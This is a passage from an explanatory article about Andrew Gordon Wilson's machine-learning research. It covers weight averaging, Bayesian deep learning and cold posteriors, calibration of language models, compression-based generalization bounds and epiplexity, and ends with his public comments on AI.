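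The general idea predates SWA, and the 2025 paper traces it to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. The paper credits SWA with renewing interest, and lists later uses in low-precision training and in learning from partly labelled data. It also describes latest weight averaging, a 2022 method descended from SWA that averages a moving window of recent checkpoints and has sped up training on language tasks. Meta averaged models from different fine-tuning runs when it built its Llama 3 language models in 2024, and its technical report cites the SWA paper.

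### From one network to many

SWA produces a single set of weights, whereas a Bayesian would use all plausible settings. The Bayesian model average is

*p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw*

Here *p(y | x, w)* is the prediction for input *x* with weights *w*, and *p(w | D)* is the posterior probability of those weights. If two settings of the weights are equally probable, and one gives a 99% chance that a photograph shows a cat while the other gives 41%, the average is 70%. Ordinary training would pick one setting and use only its prediction.

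Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers average over a sample of weights. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, obtain the sample almost for free from SWA. Their method, SWA-Gaussian or SWAG, treats the weights visited late in training as clues to the shape of the posterior and fits a Gaussian to them. The SWA solution is its mean. A full covariance matrix would be too large to store, so SWAG keeps only the variance of each weight and the last *K* deviations from the running mean, as the columns of a matrix *D̂*. It then draws new weights by

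*w = w_SWA + Σ^½ z₁ / √2 + D̂z₂ / √(2(K − 1))*

where *Σ* is the diagonal matrix of variances and *z₁* and *z₂* are random Gaussian vectors. For image classification, Maddox and colleagues averaged the predictions of 30 such draws.

They focused mainly on calibration. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points. Temperature scaling, the rival method in the last column, uses held-out data to choose one number that softens or sharpens all the predictions.

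| Test | Ordinary training | SWA | SWAG | SWA with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 4.8 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10, ResNet-164 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 16.5 |

Temperature scaling is simpler than SWAG and did better on two of these four tests. SWAG had a clear advantage when the test photographs came from a different collection, although a gap of 11 points is still large. SWAG's accuracy was about the same as SWA's. It explores only the neighbourhood of one solution, and Maddox and colleagues expect it to underestimate the uncertainty in most directions away from that solution.

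Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make the general case for averaging predictions over many settings of a network's weights. The data usually don't determine a large network's weights, so many settings fit well but disagree on new inputs. Using only one setting ignores that disagreement, and they consider this the fundamental reason that networks are overconfident. Averaging helps more when the good settings are more varied.

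This led Wilson and Izmailov to classify deep ensembles as a Bayesian approximation. To build a deep ensemble, researchers train the same network several times from different random starts and average the predictions. Many had called this a non-Bayesian alternative, and it was beating methods with "Bayesian" in their names. Wilson and Izmailov argued that the aim is to estimate the integral, and that a second sample from the same region adds little if it makes the same predictions. Separate training runs find more varied solutions. On a small regression problem where they could compute the Bayesian answer almost exactly, an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than variational inference, a standard Bayesian approximation, which was far too confident between clusters of data.

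They then combined the two ideas in MultiSWAG, which fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member of an ensemble. It needs no more training time than a deep ensemble and gave better predictions on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, but it runs many more networks at test time. Calling a deep ensemble "Bayesian" uses the word loosely, since it weights its members equally without calculating their posterior probabilities.

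### The dispute over cold posteriors

If averaging over the posterior is the right goal, a more accurate average ought to predict better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They introduced a temperature *T* into the posterior:

*p(w | D) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T), where U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)*

Bayes' rule corresponds to *T* = 1. A lower temperature concentrates the posterior on the best-fitting weights. Setting *T* = 0.1 is equivalent to counting each training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

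For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average at *T* = 1 predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Temperatures below 0.1 gave much better results, and even *T* = 0.0001 beat the single network. On IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident, and they knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that worked well at *T* = 1. Their tests suggested their sampling was accurate, so they questioned the point of approximating the posterior more closely.

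Izmailov and Wilson at NYU, with Sharad Vikram and Matthew Hoffman at Google, replied with an experiment that used much more computation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the loss surface and records its position at intervals. Given enough time, the recorded positions are samples from the true posterior. They computed each step from the whole dataset instead of estimating it from a small batch, as Wenzel and colleagues had done. One sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so they spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

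They studied the same two kinds of network, with small changes to the ResNet. They left out data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped or flipped copies of training images, because the probability of the data is no longer clearly defined when it is used. At *T* = 1 the Bayesian average performed close to its best and beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles. They concluded that the cold-posterior effect came largely from data augmentation.

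To check the sampling, they compared the variation between separate runs with the variation within each run. By this measure, one run captured nearly the full range of predictions for about 91% of CIFAR-10 outputs and 98% of IMDB outputs. Some individual weights failed the same check badly, so the evidence that the sampling worked is much stronger for the predictions than for the posterior over weights.

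The experiment showed that the Bayesian posterior can work at *T* = 1 without data augmentation, which many practitioners use because it usually improves image classifiers. In a 2022 paper on tempering and augmentation, Sanyam Kapoor, Wesley Maddox, Izmailov and Wilson argued that augmentation makes a model treat reliable labels as noisy, and that a cold posterior compensates for this. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) still described the conditions that produce the cold posterior effect as hard to identify, and noted that another proposed cause, the careful selection of clean training data, explained only part of it.

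### Two limits from his own group

The 2021 experiment also showed that the Bayesian networks predicted surprisingly badly when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, a situation where people had hoped Bayesian methods would help most. Izmailov, Patrick Nicholson, Sanae Lotfi and Wilson explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021).

If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image of handwritten digits, the weight attached to it is always multiplied by zero. The data therefore contain no information about that weight, and its posterior is the same as its prior. Each network sampled from the posterior has a random weight there, which disturbs the predictions when noise in a test image makes the pixel nonzero. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the unused weight towards zero, so the noise has little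 effect. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy an exact linear relationship that the test inputs do not.

A closer approximation to the posterior can therefore give worse predictions. Deep ensembles largely avoid this problem because each member is trained in the ordinary way. The year before, Wilson and Izmailov had judged methods by how closely they matched the exact Bayesian average, and these results weaken the case for doing so.

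The other limit is in choosing between models. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), which won an award at ICML, criticises the marginal likelihood as a guide to generalization. The marginal likelihood measures how well a model's prior fits the data, whereas a user wants to know how well the model will predict after learning from the data.

For example, suppose ten measurements, each with noise of variance 1, average exactly 1. Model A fixes the true mean at 0. Model B gives the mean a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100. The marginal likelihood is about twice as high for A, because B's prior spreads its probability over a huge range. But after updating on the data, B's estimate of the mean is very close to 1, so B will predict much better than A if the true mean is near 1.

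The marginal likelihood is a product of predictions, each made after seeing only the earlier data:

*p(D) = p(d₁) × p(d₂ | d₁) × p(d₃ | d₁, d₂) × …*

Model B predicts the first measurement very badly, before it has learned from any data, and ten measurements are too few to make up the loss. If the first measurement was 1 and the comparison counts only the other nine, the result favors B by about 28 to one. The conditional marginal likelihood is based on this idea. The paper proposes it as a partial remedy, and Wilson's team later recommended it for deep kernel learning. In experiments with neural networks, the paper found that the ordinary marginal likelihood could even rank architectures in roughly the reverse order of their test performance. The ordinary version remains useful for judging which prior better explains the data, which is different from choosing which trained model to use.

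### Teaching language models to judge their answers

Language models made the calibration problem more pressing, because they can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023), from outside Wilson's group, addressed this by applying ensembles to language models. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so training several versions and averaging them takes little compute. On six datasets, the ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than a single fine-tuned model.

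Wilson's group estimated a language model's uncertainty more directly in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024). They collected a model's answers to questions, graded them as right or wrong, and fine-tuned the model to predict the grade. The fine-tuned model estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The method is ordinary supervised learning and does not average over weights.

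Prompting alone did not produce well-calibrated confidence estimates, but training on a thousand graded examples was enough to beat the baseline methods. Training only a small classifier on the model's existing internal features was not enough. The training had to change those features, which LoRA made practical for large open models. Many of the models could also estimate the uncertainty of other models, so the method might help even when a developer does not release a model's weights. In a user study, the estimates influenced how people used the model's answers.

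These results are for models from 2024, and prompting may work better on newer ones. Among later papers, *CaliDist* (2026) bases calibration on how well a model's behaviour holds up under distraction, rather than on training with graded answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) is about whether models know the limits of their abilities. This matters more as models take on long tasks, because users need to know the chance of success before the work begins.

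## How does he explain why large models work, and what does he say about AI's future?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that theory several decades old already explains much of why networks with billions of adjustable weights give good answers. The ICML version, *Position: Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, is a position paper, so Wilson mainly argues for a view and takes most of his evidence from earlier work.

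Wilson discusses three phenomena that researchers often present as unique to deep learning. One is overparametrization, where a model has more parameters than training examples. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through any ten points, so one might expect an overparametrized model to only memorise its data.

Benign overfitting is a model's ability to fit pure noise perfectly and still generalize well when the data have structure. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this in image networks, which could learn completely random labels for their training photographs but also did well on new photographs when trained on real labels. Zhang's team concluded that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization, but Wilson replies that it "never did" require this.

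As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The second fall starts around the size at which the model can fit all its training data. Traditional theory predicts the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall.

### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson argues that large models work because they are flexible enough to represent almost anything but still favour simple solutions. He calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. A hard bias, such as fitting only straight lines, excludes some solutions altogether.

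His main example is a polynomial of high order *J*:

*f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J*

Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty that grows with the power of *x*:

*loss = misfit + Σ γ^j w_j², where γ > 1*

With *γ* = 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on *x*, 32 on *x⁵* and 32,768 on *x¹⁵*. If the data lie on a sloping line, the fitted model will be very close to that line, however large *J* is. If the data curve, the model uses higher powers only as far as the improved fit outweighs the added penalty.

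Wilson compared a 2nd-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with this penalty on three problems of varying complexity, using training sets of different sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two every time. A 150th-order version gave sensible curves for structured data and also fitted pure noise exactly, which is benign overfitting without a neural network.

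Textbooks often recommend a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson traces a well-known version of this advice, in Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. Under that prior, a high-order polynomial is unlikely to produce realistic data, so the marginal likelihood favours a lower-order one. If the prior shrank the coefficients of higher-order terms more, the marginal likelihood could favour a polynomial of any order.

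Soft biases have also worked in neural networks. In 2021 Wilson's group built networks that were biased toward symmetrical solutions but not restricted to them. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, these networks often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in. When the symmetry was only approximate, the softly biased networks did much better.

Double descent also appears in linear models. With 100 training examples and 100 features, usually only one setting of the weights fits the data exactly, and it may need large weights that cancel each other on the training examples but magnify noise on other data. With 1,000 features, infinitely many settings fit, and the standard method gives the one with the smallest weights. That setting can spread the signal over many features, so their noise partly averages out. Physicists described double descent at least as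 early as 1989.

In 2020 Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Wilson found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18. They estimated how many directions in the space of weights the data had determined. As they widened the network, this number rose until the network could fit its training data, then fell along with the test loss.

These examples show that none of the three phenomena is unique to neural networks. They are weaker evidence about why neural networks generalize, because Wilson added the polynomial's penalty by hand. He acknowledges that a network's built-in preferences take a different form.

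### A guarantee based on compression

To make the idea of simplicity precise, Wilson uses a generalization bound. For errors between 0 and 1, it is

*true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)*

Here *h* is the trained model, *n* is the number of independent training examples, and *P(h)* is a prior probability assigned to the model before anyone sees the data. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

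The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²). But training picks a model after looking at the data, and with enough candidates, one will fit by luck. If 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times, someone will probably get ten heads. The proof divides the allowed failure probability *δ* among the candidates, giving each model *h* a share *P(h)δ*. Setting exp(−2*nt*²) equal to that share and solving for *t* gives the square root in the bound. The shares add up to no more than *δ*, so the guarantee covers whichever model training selects.

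A useful prior halves the probability for each extra bit needed to store the model. Then ln(1/*P(h)*) is about 0.693 times the number of bits. With a million examples and *δ* = 0.05, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits adds

*√((69,315 + 3) / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.19*

to its training error. If it gets 5% of the training examples wrong, its true error is below about 24% with at least 95% probability. A model with a million weights stored at 32 bits each takes up 32 million bits and adds about 3.3. That guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

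The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a large network that compresses well can have a better guarantee than a small one that compresses poorly. Older measures such as Rademacher complexity depend on whether a type of model *could* fit random labels. Large networks can, so those measures give no useful guarantee even when a particular trained network is simple.

In 2022 Sanae Lotfi, Wilson and colleagues used compression to guarantee, with at least 95% probability, an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters. The guarantee is informative, because guessing would give an error of 90%, but still fairly loose, because the ordinary networks in the mode connectivity experiments had errors of about 5% to 7%.

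The main objection is that the bound takes the compressed size as given and does not explain why training finds a solution that compresses well. Many researchers credit stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each step from a small random batch of data. Wilson doubts that it is essential. He cites experiments in which training on the full dataset at every step worked nearly as well. In other experiments he cites, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data, and these networks also generalized competitively.

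He infers that, of the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize occupy far more of the space than those that don't. Guessing weights at random is too slow for ordinary training, though, so the evidence may not carry over to the largest models. Larger networks also seem to have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions, and Wilson calls the reason a "fascinating open question". His framework therefore gives a better explanation of why compressible networks generalize than of why networks become compressible.

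### Bounds for language models

Language models are a harder test because the examples are not independent. The group's first bounds for them treated each document as one example. This gave too few examples, and the bounds worked only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead counted tokens, which are words or parts of words. They used a theorem that allows each token to depend on the ones before it. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bits each occupies 140 billion bits. With the 1.2 trillion tokens in their dataset, the square-root term is about 0.2, which the theorem multiplies by the range of the loss. They obtained guarantees of better-than-random performance for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

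The guarantee covers only new draws of the next token after passages that appeared in training, not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity it bounds is still meaningful because many different words can follow most passages. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of that quantity had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied how the generalization bound changes as models grow. They considered models that make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, with about 20 training tokens per parameter at every size. In the Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss varied less from token to token as size increased. Larger models also lost less accuracy when their weights were stored with fewer bits. Both changes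 tighten the bound.

In a typical case, the training loss is about 2, which is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The bound allows the true loss to be about 1.8 higher. The guaranteed loss of 3.8 is like choosing among 45 tokens, while random guessing would mean choosing among 50,000. The real gap between training loss and true loss is usually tiny, so the theory predicts the direction of the change much better than the size of the gap.

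### What is different about neural networks

*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, a 2022 post on the blog Windows on Theory, had already argued that a purely statistical account misses crucial reasons for deep learning's success. Wilson partly agrees. He thinks neural networks are relatively distinctive in learning their own measure of similarity, as in the face-rotation example from deep kernel learning, and in showing mode connectivity.

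He also emphasises that one type of network can be useful for many kinds of problems. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible dataset. Wilson argues that real datasets tend to have short descriptions, unlike a random sample of the possible ones, and that neural networks tend towards solutions with short descriptions. This could help explain how language models trained on text can make competitive forecasts of numerical time series.

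Part of the remaining disagreement is about emphasis. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) still presents double descent as a striking departure from the classical picture but, like Wilson, connects benign overfitting to inductive bias.

### Epiplexity

A generalization bound applies to new data of the same kind as the training data. Developers also have to choose training data, hoping a model will learn things it can use elsewhere. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset. Finzi, Qiu and Yiding Jiang contributed equally, and Wilson was the last author.

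They begin with three apparent paradoxes in information theory:

1. Processing data by a fixed rule cannot add information. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess from little more than the rules.
2. The total information in a dataset does not depend on its order. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than from right to left.
3. A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced the data. Yet a reader who predicts the murderer's name in a detective story must work it out from the clues, whereas the author may simply have chosen the murderer first.

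The standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues instead give the observer a time limit *T*. They consider every program *P* that can predict the data *X* within that limit, and choose the one that minimises

*|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]*

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to describe the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

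Suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 900,000 bits of a dataset unexplained, while a 50,000-bit program leaves 700,000. The longer program has the lower total, 750,000 bits compared with 901,000, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. If the longer program is too slow for an observer to run, the epiplexity for that observer is 1,000 bits. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity for anyone, because no program can do better than guessing.

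Nobody can search through every program, so the team uses neural networks and estimates epiplexity from the training curve. They add up how far the loss on each new piece of data lies above the final loss, which gives the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the area is a triangle of one million bits. Random data produce a flat curve and simple data produce a brief drop, so both give small areas.

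This estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, which need not give an upper limit on the difference, and the implied program may not run within the time allowed. The team also developed a rigorous method, in which one network learns from another's outputs, but it is 2 to 10 times slower. The simpler method usually gives a value several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

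One experiment used the slower method to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels.

The team then used published scaling laws to extend the comparison to a trillion tokens. For unlimited compute, their formula gives about 11 gigabytes of learnable structure for language and 0.6 gigabytes for 32 × 32 pixel images. These figures depend on the rougher estimate and on a long extrapolation.

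Another experiment changed only the order of the chess data. Models that saw the final board before the moves had to work out how the game had reached that position. This order had higher epiplexity. After further training, these models did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

The chess result supports the idea that structure learned in one task can help in another. But Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee this, because much of what a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task. It is still early to judge how useful the measure is, though others have begun to use it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies it to financial markets, where an investor with limited computing power faces a similar problem.

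### His public views on AI

In May 2024, Wilson gave a talk called "How Do We Build a General Intelligence?" at a workshop in Vienna on how far away artificial general intelligence is. His outline starts with compression and the no free lunch theorems, moves on to scientific applications and ends with what "we are far away from solving".

On 27 January 2025, Wilson wrote on Bluesky that results from the Chinese company DeepSeek mostly reflected a shrinking gap between open and closed models. He predicted that in future "data and scale won't be the decisive advantage".

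On 8 August he criticised a common reading of "the bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Wilson objected to the conclusion that inductive biases no longer matter, because better ones "mean better scaling exponents". If the reducible part of a model's loss is proportional to *C^(−γ)*, where *C* is computing power, halving that part takes about a million times more computing power when *γ* = 0.05 and about a thousand times more when *γ* = 0.1.

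A better exponent would therefore be extremely valuable, but inductive biases may not be able to provide one. The 2025 paper on compute-optimal models by Finzi, Wilson and colleagues cites earlier evidence that the exponent depends considerably on the kind of data and only weakly on the architecture or training method. On that evidence, choosing better data may be more promising.

Wilson discussed the bitter lesson again in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, a two-hour Machine Learning Street Talk interview released on 19 September 2025. The interview also covered scientific discovery, Bayesian inference and the traditional fear of models with too many parameters.

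On 30 May 2025 Wilson called AI benchmarking culture "completely out of control", complaining about tables that compare dozens of methods and datasets to answer a question that perhaps nobody should still be asking. On 5 May he had written that people have a strong bias to overestimate the speed of technological change, and gave self-driving cars and AI cures for diseases as examples. Progress in mathematics soon gave evidence against this view. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and by July the mathematician Terence Tao was analysing a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the AI model Fable.

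His group's topics include AI alignment, and Wilson describes the properties he wants to select for as "aligned with our goals". But he doesn't take a position in these statements on existential risk, a pause in AI development or regulation.
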